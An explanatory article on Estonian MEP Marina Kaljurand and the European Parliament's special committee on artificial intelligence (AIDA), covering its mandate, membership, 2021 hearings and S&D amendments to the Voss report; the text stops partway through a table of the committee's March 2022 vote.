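# Marina Kaljurand and the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence (AIDA), 2020–2022

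## The committee, its members and Kaljurand's position in 2020

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber. It studied artificial intelligence from September 2020 to March 2022, and the full Parliament adopted its report, by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, in May 2022. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat who has sat in the Parliament since July 2019, was neither one of AIDA's 33 full members nor a substitute. Sven Mikser was the Estonian Social Democrat on the committee. Kaljurand was a substitute on INGE, another temporary committee of those years, which dealt with foreign interference in democratic processes, including disinformation.

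### What a special committee can do

The Parliament does most of its detailed work in standing committees, each with a permanent policy area. They amend draft laws and prepare the Parliament's position on them. LIBE, the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, is a standing committee. A special committee deals with a single subject. Under the 2020 rules, its term could not exceed twelve months unless the Parliament extended it, and it could not adopt legislative texts, according to the European Parliament's June 2020 press release *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*. Its main product is an own-initiative report, which states an opinion and has no legal force. AIDA therefore could not write binding rules on AI. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, went through standing committees, including LIBE.

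Members of the Parliament sit in political groups that cross national lines. The three largest in 2020 were the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), to which Kaljurand belongs, and the liberal Renew Europe. Each group receives committee seats according to its size in the chamber, as Science|Business' *European Parliament names MEPs on artificial intelligence, cancer plan and foreign interference* (2020) explained. The group then chooses who fills them, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament unveils composition of special committees, committee of inquiry* (2020) describes. The groups passed their appointments to the Parliament's President, who announced them in the chamber. Kaljurand's absence from AIDA was therefore decided within S&D, perhaps at her own wish.

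A full member of a committee can speak, table amendments and vote. A substitute can also speak and table amendments, but votes only in place of an absent full member. AIDA's substitutes took an active part in its work. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and Adriana Maldonado López attended the first meeting as S&D substitutes, and the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) lists them with Mikser and two other full members as signatories of a later amendment to Voss's draft. Whether Kaljurand was a substitute therefore matters, because the seat would have given her a real part in the committee's work.

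Two further roles have most of the influence over a text. The rapporteur, Voss for AIDA, drafts the report and guides it to a vote. Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur, who follows the draft and negotiates on the group's behalf. Once the committee has finished, the report goes to the full chamber, where all members of the Parliament can vote on it, including those who never attended the committee.

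### The dispute over scope

Klaus Welle, the Parliament's Secretary-General, and Antonio Tajani, a former President of the Parliament, proposed the new special committees to address major issues of the day, with the chairs shared among the three largest groups. Petitjean and Fontana covered the bargaining in early 2020 for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*. By then the groups had agreed that the EPP would chair the committee on cancer, S&D the one on disinformation and a subcommittee on tax, and Renew Europe the one on artificial intelligence.

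The groups could not agree on the title of the AI committee. S&D wanted it to deal with artificial intelligence alone, while Renew Europe wanted a mandate for digital affairs more widely. Petitjean and Fontana traced the disagreement partly to work already under way. The Parliament was preparing for a future law on digital services, and the groups already held a large number of own-initiative reports on digital policy. A committee with a broad digital mandate, chaired by Renew Europe, would have cut across them. (Kaljurand later worked on one of these files, as S&D's shadow rapporteur on a digital services report. The article gives the position as the group's, though, and names no individual S&D member.)

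The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's President and the group chairs, settled the dispute on 11 June 2020. Agence Europe reported that the AI committee would not cover digital business, although Renew Europe had hoped it would. S&D had won the main point, but the words "in a Digital Age" and the list of documents from which the committee was to start still reflected some of the wider idea.

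### Mandate and leadership

Later that month the Parliament voted to create AIDA by 574 to 41, with 72 abstentions. INGE passed by 548 to 83, with 56 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave AIDA three tasks:

- to analyse how AI would affect the EU's economy, with special attention to thirteen fields, which ranged from jobs, skills and schooling through health care, farming, transport and energy to online public services and defence;
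- to investigate the challenges of deploying AI, and its contribution to business value and growth;
- to analyse the strategies of countries outside the EU.

The committee was to send the standing committees an evaluation with common EU objectives for the medium and long term, and a roadmap for reaching them. Its starting points were four documents from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A white paper and a report on safety and liability dealt directly with AI, while documents on Europe's digital future and on data covered digital policy more broadly.

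The mandate is mostly economic. It lists defence as a subject, and its third task leads towards foreign policy, but it omits policing, courts and civil liberties, which Kaljurand's own committee handles. These subjects became part of AIDA's work anyway. Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian liberal whom the committee elected as chair, made citizens' wellbeing his first priority, by which he meant respecting their rights and removing bias as well as letting business thrive. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* reported that he also wanted the committee to look at "AI diplomacy".

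AIDA chose its chair and four vice-chairs by acclamation on 23 September 2020. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland and Birgit Sippel of Germany, both from S&D, became first and fourth vice-chairs. Geoffroy Didier of France and Edina Tóth of Hungary, both then in the EPP, became second and third. The committee's original term was twelve months, but the Parliament extended it, and it ended on 23 March 2022, according to the minutes of the committee's meeting the day before (European Parliament, 2022).

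### Who sat on AIDA

The official list of full members is in an annex to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) for 10 July, the day the President announced the appointments.

| Group | Seats | Full members, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 | Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, Maria da Graça Carvalho, Pilar del Castillo Vera, Geoffroy Didier, Eva Maydell, Radosław Sikorski, Riho Terras, Edina Tóth, Axel Voss |
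| S&D | 7 | Brando Benifei, Ibán García Del Blanco, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Sven Mikser, Dan Nica, Christel Schaldemose, Birgit Sippel |
| Renew Europe | 5 | Andrus Ansip, Svenja Hahn, Stéphane Séjourné, Susana Solís Pérez, Dragoş Tudorache |
| Identity and Democracy | 3 | Christine Anderson, Jordan Bardella, Alessandra Basso |
| Greens/EFA | 3 | David Cormand, Alexandra Geese, Kim van Sparrentak |
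| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | Adam Bielan, Geert Bourgeois, Kosma Złotowski |
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 2 | Elena Kountoura, Emmanuel Maurel |
| Non-attached | 1 | Miroslav Radačovský |

Three of the 33 were Estonians: Mikser, Terras and Ansip, a former prime minister and European Commission vice-president. ERR News gave the same three names at the time in *MEPs Ansip, Mikser, Terras appointed members of AI committee*. The attendance register in the same minutes shows that Kaljurand was at work in the Parliament that day.

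Groups can change their appointments, so a list from July 2020 does not establish who sat on the committee later. Two groups made changes within weeks. Van Sparrentak and Bourgeois, full members in July, are listed as substitutes in the European Parliament's *Procès verbal* (2020), the French-language minutes of AIDA's first meeting. All seven of S&D's July appointees were still full members and attended that meeting.

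The July annex lists only full members, so the evidence on substitutes comes from attendance lists. Sixteen substitutes came to the first meeting, four of them from S&D: Evelyne Gebhardt, Eva Kaili, Leitão-Marques and Maldonado López. A fifth S&D substitute, Franco Roberti, is on the attendance list for the March 2021 hearings, in the minutes of the European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021). Kaljurand is on neither list, but she could have been a substitute who missed both occasions.

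The Parliament's dated service records for its members are better evidence. The European Parliament's *Andrus ANSIP* page, for instance, has an entry for AIDA running from 14 September 2020 to 23 March 2022. Kaljurand's record has no AIDA entry. It lists her as a full member of LIBE and a substitute on three committees: industry, research and energy; women's rights and gender equality; and INGE. CYBERSEC Forum's 2021 speaker biography, *Marina Kaljurand (online)*, matches this record on LIBE and industry. It also lists her as then S&D shadow rapporteur on two files, terrorist content online and the report on digital services.

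S&D published no explanation for choosing Mikser over Kaljurand, but it seems likely that the group was spreading its seats across national delegations. Its seven full members on AIDA came from seven different countries: Italy, Spain, Finland, Estonia, Romania, Denmark and Germany. Its seven on INGE also came from seven different countries, as did its seven on the cancer committee. If so, the group would have sent no more than one Estonian to AIDA as a full member. Kaljurand could still have been given a substitute's seat, and the pattern doesn't show which of the two wanted the place more.

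### Why Kaljurand's name seems to belong there

On paper, Kaljurand looks like an obvious candidate for a committee that was to study defence and other countries' AI strategies. She had been ambassador to Russia and to the United States, and Estonia's foreign minister in 2015 and 2016. She served twice as Estonia's expert in a United Nations group that negotiated over how states should behave in cyberspace. From 2017 to 2019 she chaired the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international body that proposed norms for states and companies, including one to protect the "public core" of the internet from attack. The European Leadership Network also lists her on a UN panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and 2019 and, from 2020, on the UN's advisory board on disarmament. Most of this work concerned network security and international law rather than artificial intelligence itself,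 but it is close to what Tudorache meant by AI diplomacy. She and Mikser are even easier to confuse because he had also been foreign minister, from 2016 to 2019.

Someone searching for Kaljurand's name could confuse two other bodies with AIDA. One is the Parliament's Intergroup on Artificial Intelligence and Digital. Its membership list of 19 April 2024, the European Parliament's *Interfraktionelle Arbeitsgruppe Künstliche Intelligenz und Digitalisierung* (2024), includes Kaljurand and three other Estonians, Mikser, Ansip and Yana Toom. Several MEPs who had served on AIDA are also listed, including Voss, and two more, del Castillo Vera and Maydell, co-chaired the intergroup. An intergroup is an informal forum where members from different political groups exchange views and meet civil society. The Parliament recognises intergroups but does not count them as official bodies, and this list dates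 from two years after AIDA closed.

The other is the European Internet Forum, an association open to any member of the Parliament who supports its mission. Kaljurand chairs its steering committee and Voss is vice-chair, according to the forum's *Members of European Parliament (MEPs)* page. The forum deals with digital policy, but it is outside the Parliament's committee system and had no part in AIDA's mandate.

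## The 2021 hearings on foreign policy, defence and democracy

In March and April 2021 AIDA held three hearings on diplomacy, security, and the protection of democratic debate from interference, all subjects close to Kaljurand's own. The minutes do not list her as present or as a speaker at any of them, including the joint April hearing with INGE, which she could have attended as an INGE substitute.

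The minutes of each hearing name the experts, the members who spoke (in speaking order) and everyone on the attendance list, but they don't record what was said. AIDA also published two working papers, one on the two March hearings and one on the April hearing. Each summarises the experts' arguments and includes written contributions from the political groups. These contributions state the groups' positions, so the S&D contribution cannot be attributed to any one member of the group.

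### Diplomacy and common rules, 1 March

AIDA held the first hearing with the Parliament's foreign affairs committee. The title raised the question of whether countries' rules for AI were converging, and European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI* included a second question, how the EU could use its "regulatory leadership" in a global race. The hearing followed a European Commission proposal in December 2020 for an AI agreement with the United States, which would set common standards based on shared values and existing international law. A month before the proposal, the majority on the US Senate's foreign relations committee had also argued for closer cooperation, partly because of the risk of falling behind China, according to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021).

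Kristin de Peyron, of the EU's diplomatic service, said the EU could spread its approach by using foreign companies' desire to sell in its single market and by working directly with other regulators. She distinguished the EU's approach from China's and Russia's and, to some extent, from the American one. She welcomed cooperation with the United States. Bruno Sportisse, head of the French digital research institute Inria, said Europe was short of digital skills and research money, a weakness that rules would not fix.

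Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of the US Congress, argued that technology companies should not be able to avoid all regulation by claiming that it would stifle innovation. She said AI most often misclassified women, older people and people with darker skin, and that anything illegal in the real world was also illegal in an algorithm. Agostinho Almeida, who led a technology policy centre in Colombia, described Latin American work on guidelines for governments that buy AI.

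Irakli Beridze, from the UN's crime and justice research institute, favoured non-binding guidance on the use of AI in policing and counter-terrorism. The hearing's most direct link to Kaljurand's earlier work was the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, on which she had sat and to which the institute had contributed.

Two S&D members spoke: Ibán García del Blanco for AIDA and Tonino Picula for the foreign affairs committee. Mikser attended, but the European Parliament's minutes do not list him among the speakers.

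### Cybersecurity, defence and autonomous weapons, 4 March

The second hearing, with the subcommittee on security and defence, was mostly about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Parliament had called for a ban on them in 2018 and addressed them again in a January 2021 resolution. The experts discussed what a ban or a treaty would have to contain.

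Their shared test was "meaningful human control". Anja Dahlmann, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, said that, at a minimum, a human operator must understand the situation and be able to intervene. Pieter Elands, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, thought control was achievable if people set the goals and the legal and ethical limits and the machine acted only within them. He also raised a difficulty for the Parliament's position, arguing that a full prohibition of weapons that lack meaningful human control is impossible without an internationally agreed definition of the term.

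Elizabeth Minor, of the campaign group Article 36, wanted a treaty that would prohibit some systems and oblige states to keep control over the rest. She wanted Europe to lead on it and saw the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, as a place to set a legal bar against weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Dahlmann preferred a mixture of binding law and softer rules that could change with the technology. She suggested that EU countries first agree a definition among themselves, which partly answered Elands, although the definition would bind nobody outside the EU.

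François Arbault, the Commission's director for the defence industry, explained that the planned AI Act would leave out military uses because the EU had no legal basis to include them. The fund's conditions, which require projects to comply with international, EU and national law, would still apply. The final AI Act does exclude military use, and AIDA went on to call for international regulation of autonomous weapons, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted.

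Two other speakers were more concerned with keeping a technological lead. In *Opening remarks*, NATO's deputy secretary general, Geoană (2021), called AI the alliance's priority among new technologies. He pointed out that much of it now comes from private companies and has civilian as well as military uses, so NATO had to adopt it quickly while stopping adversaries from acquiring it. He said Russia and China were developing AI "with little regard for human rights and data privacy". He argued for common rules partly on practical grounds, because using AI effectively would require trust between allies and from the public. Gilman Louie, of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, proposed a high-level EU–US dialogue and a technology coalition of democracies.

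The experts seem to have said little about cybersecurity, although it was in the hearing's title. Geoană recalled NATO's condemnation of cyberattacks on hospitals and others fighting the pandemic. The working paper's summary does not mention how states should behave in cyberspace, the subject Kaljurand had negotiated at the UN. The hearing was therefore further from her expertise than its title suggests.

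Benifei and Mikser spoke for S&D. The minutes list Mikser as a speaker for the foreign affairs committee, although he was a full member of AIDA. Riho Terras, another Estonian on AIDA, also spoke, and Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal and vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee, gave closing remarks. The minutes do not show whether Benifei or Mikser supported a ban on autonomous weapons, or which kind of treaty they preferred.

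### Democracy and disinformation, 15 April

The joint hearing with INGE took place mostly by videoconference. Its organisers asked how AI was affecting elections, political participation and policymaking institutions. AIDA ran the first panel, on AI and the future of democracy, and INGE ran the second, on disinformation. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and the Future of Democracy’* (2021) summarises both panels.

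Yannis Theocharis, of the Technical University of Munich, had studied abuse of politicians on social media. Popular female politicians received more of it than men, and some of it targeted their gender. AI could help by moderating posts, replying to abuse automatically, or prompting users to reconsider before posting. But legal systems and platforms define hate speech differently, and divisive posts often increase engagement, so companies may have little reason to use tools that reduce them.

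Karen Kornbluh, of the German Marshall Fund, argued that removing false content after publication comes too late because it has already spread. She wanted governments to apply existing consumer protection and harassment law online as well as develop new AI tools. Aza Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, was worried that platforms can know more about a person than a doctor or lawyer does, without the duties those professions owe their clients. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of AlgorithmWatch, said that disinformation appeals to people through emotion and political loyalty more than through belief in the facts. If so, correcting the facts will probably have a limited effect.

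On the second panel, Alex Stamos, director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the members that domestic actors carry out the vast majority of online disinformation and political interference. This challenged an assumption behind INGE's work, that the main danger comes from abroad. A foreign operator may plant an idea, but domestic politicians then amplify it and people no longer see where it came from.

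In *Building resilience to disinformation (both foreign and domestic)*, Nielsen, a political communication researcher at Oxford, reported results from a survey covering 20 EU countries. Asked which source of false or misleading information online worried them most, 38% of respondents named their own country's government, politicians or parties, and 11% named foreign governments. The working paper wrongly calls the 38% a majority. Nielsen also cited an American study in which fake news made up 0.15% of people's daily media use. The survey measured worry rather than exposure, and the study covered only the United States, so neither shows how much foreign disinformation Europeans see. But Nielsen's warning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He argued that if politicians act only against foreign sources, some of the public will think the politicians are protecting themselves. He recommended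 spending on independent news media, fact-checkers, research and media literacy.

Anna Bulakh, of the company Disinfo.Tech, focused on synthetic media. She said the number of deepfake videos online had risen from about 14,000 in 2019 to about 4 billion in 2020, after certain apps became popular. Most of a total that large must be entertainment. She proposed international standards for labelling content and recording where it came from.

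Raphaël Glucksmann, the French S&D member who chaired INGE, still emphasised foreign actors. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs discuss the impact of AI and tech developments on democracy* (2021), he called for "ambitious and extensive" legislation on digital services and new tools against disinformation campaigns launched from abroad, and wanted to preserve free speech. His emphasis fits INGE's mandate but is hard to reconcile with what Stamos and Nielsen had just told the committee. Four other S&D members spoke, Kumpula-Natri and Leitão-Marques in the first panel and Pierfrancesco Majorino and Kaili in the second.

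### How S&D's position compared with the others

The working paper on the April hearing has contributions from six groups. The European Conservatives and Reformists did not supply one.

| Group | Surveillance | Platforms and disinformation | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | Not mentioned, apart from privacy and data protection | Proportionate rules, enforcement and awareness campaigns | Not mentioned |
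| S&D | Not mentioned | Automated tools only with strong evidence, and never in place of law; media literacy | An international agreement on ethical and democratic AI, with like-minded partners |
| Renew Europe | Clear rules against mass surveillance and social scoring by governments | Ethical principles for developers; cybersecurity and education | An alliance of democracies to set standards |
| Identity and Democracy | Not mentioned | More attention to foreign actors; a balance with free speech | Not mentioned |
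| Greens/EFA | Governments should fight mass surveillance and social scoring | Question the business model of the large platforms | Europe should set rules and red lines worldwide |
| The Left | A complete ban on biometric mass surveillance and facial recognition | Oppose the power of large platforms; filtering under democratic scrutiny | Not mentioned |

S&D's most distinctive point was its caution about automated remedies. In its contribution, the group asked for strong evidence before anyone used two of the tools Theocharis had described, automated replies and prompts to users, and insisted that they could only complement legislation. The Left, by contrast, accepted that AI could be useful for filtering content if there was democratic scrutiny. The Greens thought the platforms' business model was the problem and did not want to give the companies more power.

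S&D's silence on surveillance is more surprising. The Left asked for the strictest measure, a complete ban on biometric surveillance (the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features), and Renew Europe and the Greens both opposed mass surveillance by governments. S&D asked instead for the law to treat some AI systems as "high-risk", including those used in courts and democratic processes. This is close to the wording of the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which came out six days after the hearing, so S&D was supporting an existing plan. The silence does not show that the group was indifferent to surveillance, because its contribution is only a paragraph long and, when the Parliament voted on the Voss report a year later, the S&D Group's *Artificial intelligence must benefit humans* warned against a "surveillance society".

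None of the six contributions names the United States. S&D's "like-minded partners" and Renew Europe's democratic alliance presumably both include it, but S&D wanted an agreement and Renew Europe wanted a bloc that would set standards. Tudorache, the liberal chair of AIDA, was more explicit after the March hearings, calling for a stronger "digital transatlantic partnership" and for military systems that work with NATO's. The groups' differences became more visible on 30 September, when AIDA discussed international cooperation the day after EU and US officials had met in Pittsburgh. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation* reported that the groups' approaches seemed to differ.

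None of the six contributions mentions weapons either. Weapons had been a subject for the March hearing, but the minutes list the speakers and not their positions.

### Kaljurand and the attendance lists

The joint hearing of 15 April was the next scheduled meeting of both INGE and AIDA, so Kaljurand was entitled to take part as an INGE substitute. The Swedish-language minutes, the European Parliament's *AIDA-INGE-utskottens offentliga utfrågning* (2021), list five INGE substitutes as present, none from S&D. Her absence was not unusual for a substitute and is not evidence of how interested she was in the subject.

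She is also missing from the attendance lists of three other AIDA meetings in 2021, on AI and the environment (European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 27 janvier 2021* (2021)), data strategy (European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021)), and bias in AI systems (European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 30 novembre 2021* (2021)). The lists have a separate section for members who attend without a seat on the committee. Pascal Canfin, chair of the environment committee, appears there in January, so Kaljurand should have been listed if she had attended.

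The attendance lists contain mistakes. In the November minutes, Kumpula-Natri is among the speakers but not on the attendance list. The staff could therefore have left Kaljurand off the list at any one meeting, but they are unlikely to have done so every time, and she is not among the speakers either. A stronger reason for caution is that AIDA held other meetings. On 30 September alone it approved the minutes of four others, from May, June and July. Kaljurand could also have followed any of the hearings on the public webstream without appearing on a list.

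The recordings contain the words of the members who did speak. *Global challenges of AI, a perspective from AIDA* (Scheuren, 2021), a list of links from an official in the committee's secretariat, includes the webstream and a page for verbatim reports. The arguments that Mikser and Benifei made on 4 March remain unknown until someone checks a recording or a transcript, and S&D's written contribution in April is not a substitute for them.

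## The Voss report: S&D amendments and the votes of 2022

Axel Voss presented his draft report to AIDA on 9 November 2021. After four months of amendments and negotiation, the committee adopted a much-changed text on 22 March 2022, with the support of all six S&D members who voted. The full Parliament approved it on 3 May. S&D members most clearly influenced the passages about risk and fundamental rights, but they seem not to have secured the European AI agency that some of them wanted. Kaljurand did not vote in committee, and the published totals for the plenary vote do not show whether or how she voted.

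### Voss's draft

Voss (2021) wrote in *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* that the EU was losing a global technology race. He called the race "a fight for survival" and warned that, without swift action, the EU would become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". Only eight of the world's top 200 digital companies were based in the EU, he wrote, and only 7% of EU companies used AI. He cited figures from Deutsche Bank's research arm that put private investment in AI in 2018 at €3.4 billion in the EU, €21 billion in China and €31 billion in the United States.

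Voss thought the EU was ahead only in regulation. If it passed the world's first general law on AI, other countries might adopt its standards, as many had done with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. But he wanted a light law. He thought that only "a very small number of use cases" were risky enough to need regulation, and that businesses should regulate themselves for the rest. Developers of high-risk systems would assess the risks themselves before putting a product on the market, and the authorities would check afterwards. He suggested that small companies would benefit from an exemption for sales between businesses, and he criticised policymakers who called for bans without first analysing whether a ban was necessary.

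Voss wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems. Their developers would have to keep logs and build in "kill switches" so that a person could stop the system at once. Operators would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault, and would have to carry insurance.

Voss also wrote that European developers often lacked enough high-quality data to train their systems and struggled with strict data protection rules. The GDPR lets companies use only the data they need, and only for the purpose for which they collected it. He thought autonomous AI systems were at odds with both principles. He blamed consent rules for delays in medical research, and argued that overly strict data protection could make AI more biased because developers would have less data to train it on. That is possible where a group is missing from the data, but Voss conceded that more data might not remove biases that already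 exist in society.

Much of this concerned LIBE, Kaljurand's own committee. Voss listed it among the committees that should make sure the EU got a "favourable regulatory environment" with better access to data, and among those that should respond to new security threats. Voss also proposed that the EU name and sanction the states behind AI-powered cyberattacks, the quite specific passage closest to Kaljurand's earlier work on cyberspace, and wanted the EU to consider using AI, in close cooperation with NATO, for counter-strikes against repeat offenders.

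Because the Parliament limits the length of such reports, Voss left many of his recommendations out of the official draft. He put a 55-page version on his own website and announced that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments.

### The objection to the "race"

The report had a "rocky start", according to Bertuzzi (2022), a journalist who covered the committee's vote. Progressive groups, a label that usually covers S&D, the Greens and The Left, criticised Voss's narrative as too focused on international competition and the EU's inevitable decline. The Left made a similar objection in an amendment, which stated that Europe's race to lead in AI should not come at the expense of other countries' development or citizens' rights.

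Voss defended the framing when he presented the draft, telling the committee that without action now, EU values might be "marginalised" and European companies "sidelined", as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft 'Voss' report presented to European Parliament urges EU* reported. So he saw competitiveness as a way to protect European values. He held to this in December, when he and 16 colleagues proposed adding that the EU's approach should let Europe "seize all the competitiveness potential for its economy" and ensure people's wellbeing.

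The committee nevertheless rewrote the opening paragraphs, as a comparison with Voss (2022), in *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, makes clear.

| Subject | Opening of the draft, November 2021 | Opening of the committee's report, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The contest | A "global tech race" for great-power status | A "global competition" driven by the economic value of AI |
| The cost of inaction | The EU becomes a "digital colony" | The EU has to follow rules and standards set by others |
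| Who misuses digital tools | Authoritarian states and their proxies | Autocratic governments and "some corporate actors" |
| Why Europe lags | It fails to commercialise its inventions | It invests far less, and a few platforms, mostly American, dominate many markets |
| The risks of AI | Most developments are positive | Certain uses can endanger fundamental rights |

The committee also corrected the draft's figure for AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030, from €11 billion to €11 trillion.

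The progressive groups made the wording calmer and added large companies as part of the problem, but Voss kept his main point. The adopted resolution still states that the EU has lagged behind China and the United States and that others, often undemocratic, may set future standards, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. The press release on the committee's vote, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, also kept the word "race".

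### Who signed the S&D amendments

Members tabled 1,384 amendments by the deadline of 16 December 2021, and the Parliament published them in five files. The Greens and The Left each tabled theirs on behalf of the whole group. S&D's amendments carry the names of individual members, so they show what those members were prepared to sign rather than a formal group position.

Amendments 826 to 863 deal with how the EU should regulate and supervise AI. S&D members tabled twelve of them, and nine people signed at least one of the twelve: Brando Benifei, Ibán García del Blanco, Ivo Hristov, Eva Kaili, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, Adriana Maldonado López, Sven Mikser and Christel Schaldemose. Only Mikser and Leitão-Marques signed all twelve. Mikser was the only Estonian Social Democrat to sign any of them, and Kaljurand signed none.

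Kaljurand signed none of the 38 amendments in that range. A third-party database of her amendments lists none on the Voss report. Such a database could miss a co-signature, so searching all five files would give better evidence.

### An agency or a board

The members disagreed over who should supervise the future AI laws. Voss wanted a European AI Board made up of national supervisors, data protection authorities and other EU bodies, and opposed "a costly new EU Agency for AI". A board would mostly bring existing authorities together, while an agency would have its own staff and could build up expertise.

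In amendment 826, García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Maldonado López, Leitão-Marques and Mikser answered Voss's argument about cost by calling an agency the "most suitable, efficient and best cost-effective mechanism", because supervising AI would need expertise from many disciplines. The agency would coordinate the national authorities, review incident reports every year and give technical guidance, with special help for small companies. The same five and Kaili signed another amendment that would have had the agency develop certificates of compliance and promote the EU's approach abroad.

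Of the other S&D amendments to the same paragraph, one simply called for a "body". In another, Kaili, Mikser and three others asked for an AI Board, as Voss had. The same five also asked the Commission and member states to "consider" a regulatory agency with much stronger powers. It could investigate suspected rights violations after a complaint or on evidence from whistle-blowers and journalists, and could approve or reject the use of algorithms in sensitive fields such as private health care. The text refers to a process "we proposed for the public sector" that the amendment does not contain, so the members probably copied that part from an earlier document.

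Kumpula-Natri, Leitão-Marques and Mikser signed all five versions. They can't have wanted both a board and an agency equally as the main supervisor, so they were probably keeping several options open for the negotiations. Quoting amendment 826 alone as Mikser's view, or as S&D's, would be a mistake.

No other group asked for an agency in its amendments to this paragraph. Renew Europe members led by Andrus Ansip "strongly" preferred the board, and The Left kept Voss's preference for it. The Greens wanted to reduce the passage to a call for an adequately resourced mechanism, without choosing between a board and an agency.

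The committee seems to have settled the question of an agency by leaving it out of its report. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), the report called for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement of AI-related legislation". The summary mentions neither an agency nor a board. Most of the quoted wording comes from Ansip's amendment, but "AI-related legislation" comes from the S&D amendment that had asked for a "body". S&D members did not get their agency, and the committee apparently also dropped Voss's statement against one.

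### Which uses of AI need rules

S&D had more success on risk. Voss had written that the law should not regulate AI as a technology and that any intervention should depend "solely" on the risk of a particular use. He wanted legal safeguards for a minority of high-risk uses and self-regulation for the "vast majority". S&D, the Greens and The Left proposed deleting this paragraph.

The nine S&D members proposed a new paragraph in its place. In it, they welcomed the Commission's proposal for the AI Act and suggested that outside assessors, rather than developers, might have to check high-risk systems. Public authorities would have to assess a system's impact before using it. The members also insisted that "low-risk" did not mean "risk-free", and that users and consumers needed to be told about low-risk systems too. As a fallback, five of them offered a rewrite of Voss's paragraph that took account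 of risks to society as well as to individuals and allowed public authorities to audit companies that regulated themselves.

The final wording is a compromise that combines several of these proposals, and it is closer to S&D's fallback than to the draft. The committee agreed that it is "not always" AI as a technology that needs regulating, a phrase from an amendment by Dragoş Tudorache, Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné. The level of regulation should fit the "individual and/or societal risk", S&D's phrase. High-risk uses need "strict" additional safeguards, another S&D word, and low-risk uses may in some cases need transparency towards users and consumers. The European Parliament's summary includes neither the self-regulation Voss had wanted nor the public audits S&D had proposed.

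Amendments also changed the paragraph on the aims of the EU's strategy. Voss had put the individual's "dignity and individual freedoms" at the centre. The final version puts the individual and "the protection of their fundamental rights" at the centre of all "political and legislative considerations". The first phrase came from The Left and the second from S&D. S&D members also added that the approach should be "trustworthy".

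It is harder to explain why all nine members behind one S&D amendment wanted to delete a paragraph with a call for lawmakers to define AI in line with the work of like-minded democracies in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Only eight months earlier, S&D had asked for an international agreement on AI with like-minded partners. The members gave no reason, but perhaps they didn't want to limit the negotiators on the AI Act, who still had to settle the definition.

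### Facial recognition and autonomous weapons

Voss openly favoured biometric technology. He thought it could be "highly appropriate and beneficial", with examples ranging from finding victims of human trafficking to punishing illegal parking. He wrote that the police should make full use of digital technology against serious crime, including real-time facial recognition "in select locations". He argued that carefully developed algorithms might be more neutral than human officers. Elsewhere in the draft he acknowledged serious wrongdoing with such systems inside the EU, and objected that private companies sold sensitive data with little supervision. He also rejected unrestricted scoring of citizens by public authorities.

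The committee's report put more weight on the dangers. Members warned that AI could enable mass surveillance and threaten the rights to privacy and data protection. They asked the Commission and national governments not to fund programmes for mass surveillance or social scoring. Withholding funds is much weaker than a ban, and the European Parliament's summary mentions no ban on facial recognition. If the full text has none either, the outcome fell well short of the complete ban that The Left had demanded in 2021.

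Voss worried about Russian and Chinese research into lethal weapons that operate without human oversight, and he warned that armed groups could soon turn cheap drones into such weapons. He agreed with studies that compared AI's possible effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons. Yet the official draft did not call for a ban or a treaty. Voss doubted that the world's powers would agree even on minimum standards, because the stakes were too high. He wanted to exempt purely military uses from civilian AI law so that the EU would not fall behind adversaries with fewer constraints.

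The committee's report expressed the same concern about research into autonomous weapons and, like Voss, stressed how hard it would be to reach a global consensus on minimum standards.

S&D, which publicly warned of a "surveillance society", may have pushed for the stronger wording on surveillance. But other groups also wanted limits on surveillance, and the negotiators merged many amendments into common texts. The European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), the last of the five files, contains the amendments to Voss's paragraphs on police facial recognition and military AI. Any claim that S&D won or lost on these points would have to start with those amendments.

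### The committee vote

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated in European* reported that by 10 February 2022 members had finished negotiating only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as the passage on medicine. They therefore settled most of the report, including the chapters on regulation and security, in less than six weeks.

On 22 March the committee adopted every compromise amendment, and the individual amendments that these covered lapsed. It then adopted the whole report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) records each vote by name:

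| Group | Vote |
|---|---|
| EPP | 9 in favour |
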